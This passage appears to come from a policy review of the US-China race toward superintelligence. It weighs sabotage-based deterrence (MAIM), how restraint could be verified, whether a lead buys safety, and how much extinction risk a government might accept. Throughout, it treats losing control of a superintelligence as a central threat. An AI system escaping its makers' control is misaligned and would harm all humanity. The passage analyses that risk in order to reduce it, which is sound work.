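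MAIM also works only if both governments believe the threat of sabotage beforehand. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't take that threat seriously and could provoke sabotage without realizing it.

A temporary delay could still be valuable because it would give researchers and diplomats more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or a race would be more likely to cause a nuclear war. The proposal seems most useful as a warning to anyone who recommends racing, because if sabotage is likely enough to deter China, it is also likely enough to spoil an American attempt to win.

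### Whether restraint can be verified

The best practical objection to holding back is that a country can't be sure its rival is holding back too. Being left behind is the worst outcome in all four versions of the payoffs, and a promise to hold back is of little use if nobody can check it.

Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them without requiring inspections, and then secretly built an enormous programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists put speed before safety partly because they feared the United States would catch up, although the United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969.

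Katzke and Futerman explain that agreements like this are hard to check because inspectors must see enough to be confident that a country is complying, without learning its other military secrets. This is especially difficult for technologies with many civilian and military uses. They therefore consider a treaty on AI in general hopeless, but think one on superintelligence could work, because building it would require exceptionally large data centres that satellites could see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could provide further checks.

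They also argue that the checks don't have to be perfect. With the last set of payoffs in the table above, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will hold back too. With Katzke and Futerman's own illustrative payoffs, which make a race look much worse than mutual restraint, the threshold is one in nine.

That is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but satellites may be less useful than it implies. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. American companies already run many huge data centres for ordinary business, so a secret project could use one of those. A software explosion would be even harder to detect, because it needs no new buildings. Rendall and colleagues, who also favour cooperation, expect that better algorithms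 will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

The one-in-nine figure also depends on both governments agreeing about the danger. A government that sees little risk of losing control is still in the first row of the table, where it should race even if it is sure its rival will hold back. Inspections that show each government what its rival is doing can't change what either one wants.

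Some forms of cooperation need less trust. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. Rendall and colleagues give an example from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement if both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it, but when the prize for coming first is large, it works only for some sizes of lead.

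The difficulty of verifying compliance is a strong objection to a treaty that would require the United States to stop while trusting China to do the same. It is a much weaker objection to shared safety research, or to a country's own decision to keep its precautions.

### Whether a larger lead makes the winner safer

Supporters of racing also say that a country well ahead has room to be careful. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this claim. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. At full enmity, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the chance that the winner causes a disaster from 80% to 40%.

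In the model, a team's capability is fixed, so it can only improve its chances of winning by giving up precautions, which makes the race dangerous. The result therefore supports gaining a lead by other means, such as protecting secrets, training more researchers or keeping chips from the rival. These measures can backfire if they make the rival more hostile. If a country doubles its lead but enmity also doubles, the formula gives the same safety level as before.

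A rival that is far behind may also take desperate risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap made a race safer when enmity was low but more dangerous when it was high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when the country that is behind will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two countries are only moderately hostile, or the one that is behind is not very capable, it waits unless it catches up. China is highly capable, and hostility would be more than moderate in a struggle for control of the world, so China might not wait if it were behind.

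Finally, the leader has to use its extra time for safety, since a lead provides no extra safety if the leader spends all of it trying to get further ahead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both say they would do this. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would, because the Trump administration has called for global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers wanted.

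### If the rival's victory would be permanent

The racers' last reply is that some risks are worth taking to avoid permanent rule by a hostile dictatorship. Ordinary defeats are rarely final, but a government with superintelligence might be able to prevent every future revolt. Enmity, as *Racing to the Precipice* defines it, would then be close to 1, meaning that a rival's victory is almost as bad as a disaster. It could even exceed 1 for someone who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but the paper leaves out this case.

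People have taken extreme positions on both sides of this question. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who warn that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return in an AI race and lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when considering whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race.

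Katzke and Futerman show how a government could decide to race without holding a view as extreme as the slogan. Suppose the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead and accept a 10% chance of human extinction.

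The reasoning is valid, but it leaves out the other harms racing might cause. If going ahead also carried a 15% chance of provoking a disastrous war, the total risk would be about 23.5%, and stopping would be safer. The example also assumes that the United States is so close to superintelligence that going ahead would completely remove the Chinese threat. A country several years away can't assume that, because it might race, keep control of its AI, and still find that China had caught up or had started racing in response.

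How much extinction risk is acceptable depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with extinction. Someone who thinks permanent Chinese domination would be half as bad should accept at most one extra percentage point of extinction risk for every two points by which racing reduces the chance of Chinese domination. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad should accept at most one point for every point of reduction. Even then, racing makes sense only if it makes a Chinese victory much less likely. The reduction may be small, because the United States is already ahead and there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first. American racing could even make a Chinese victory more likely if it persuaded China to race too.
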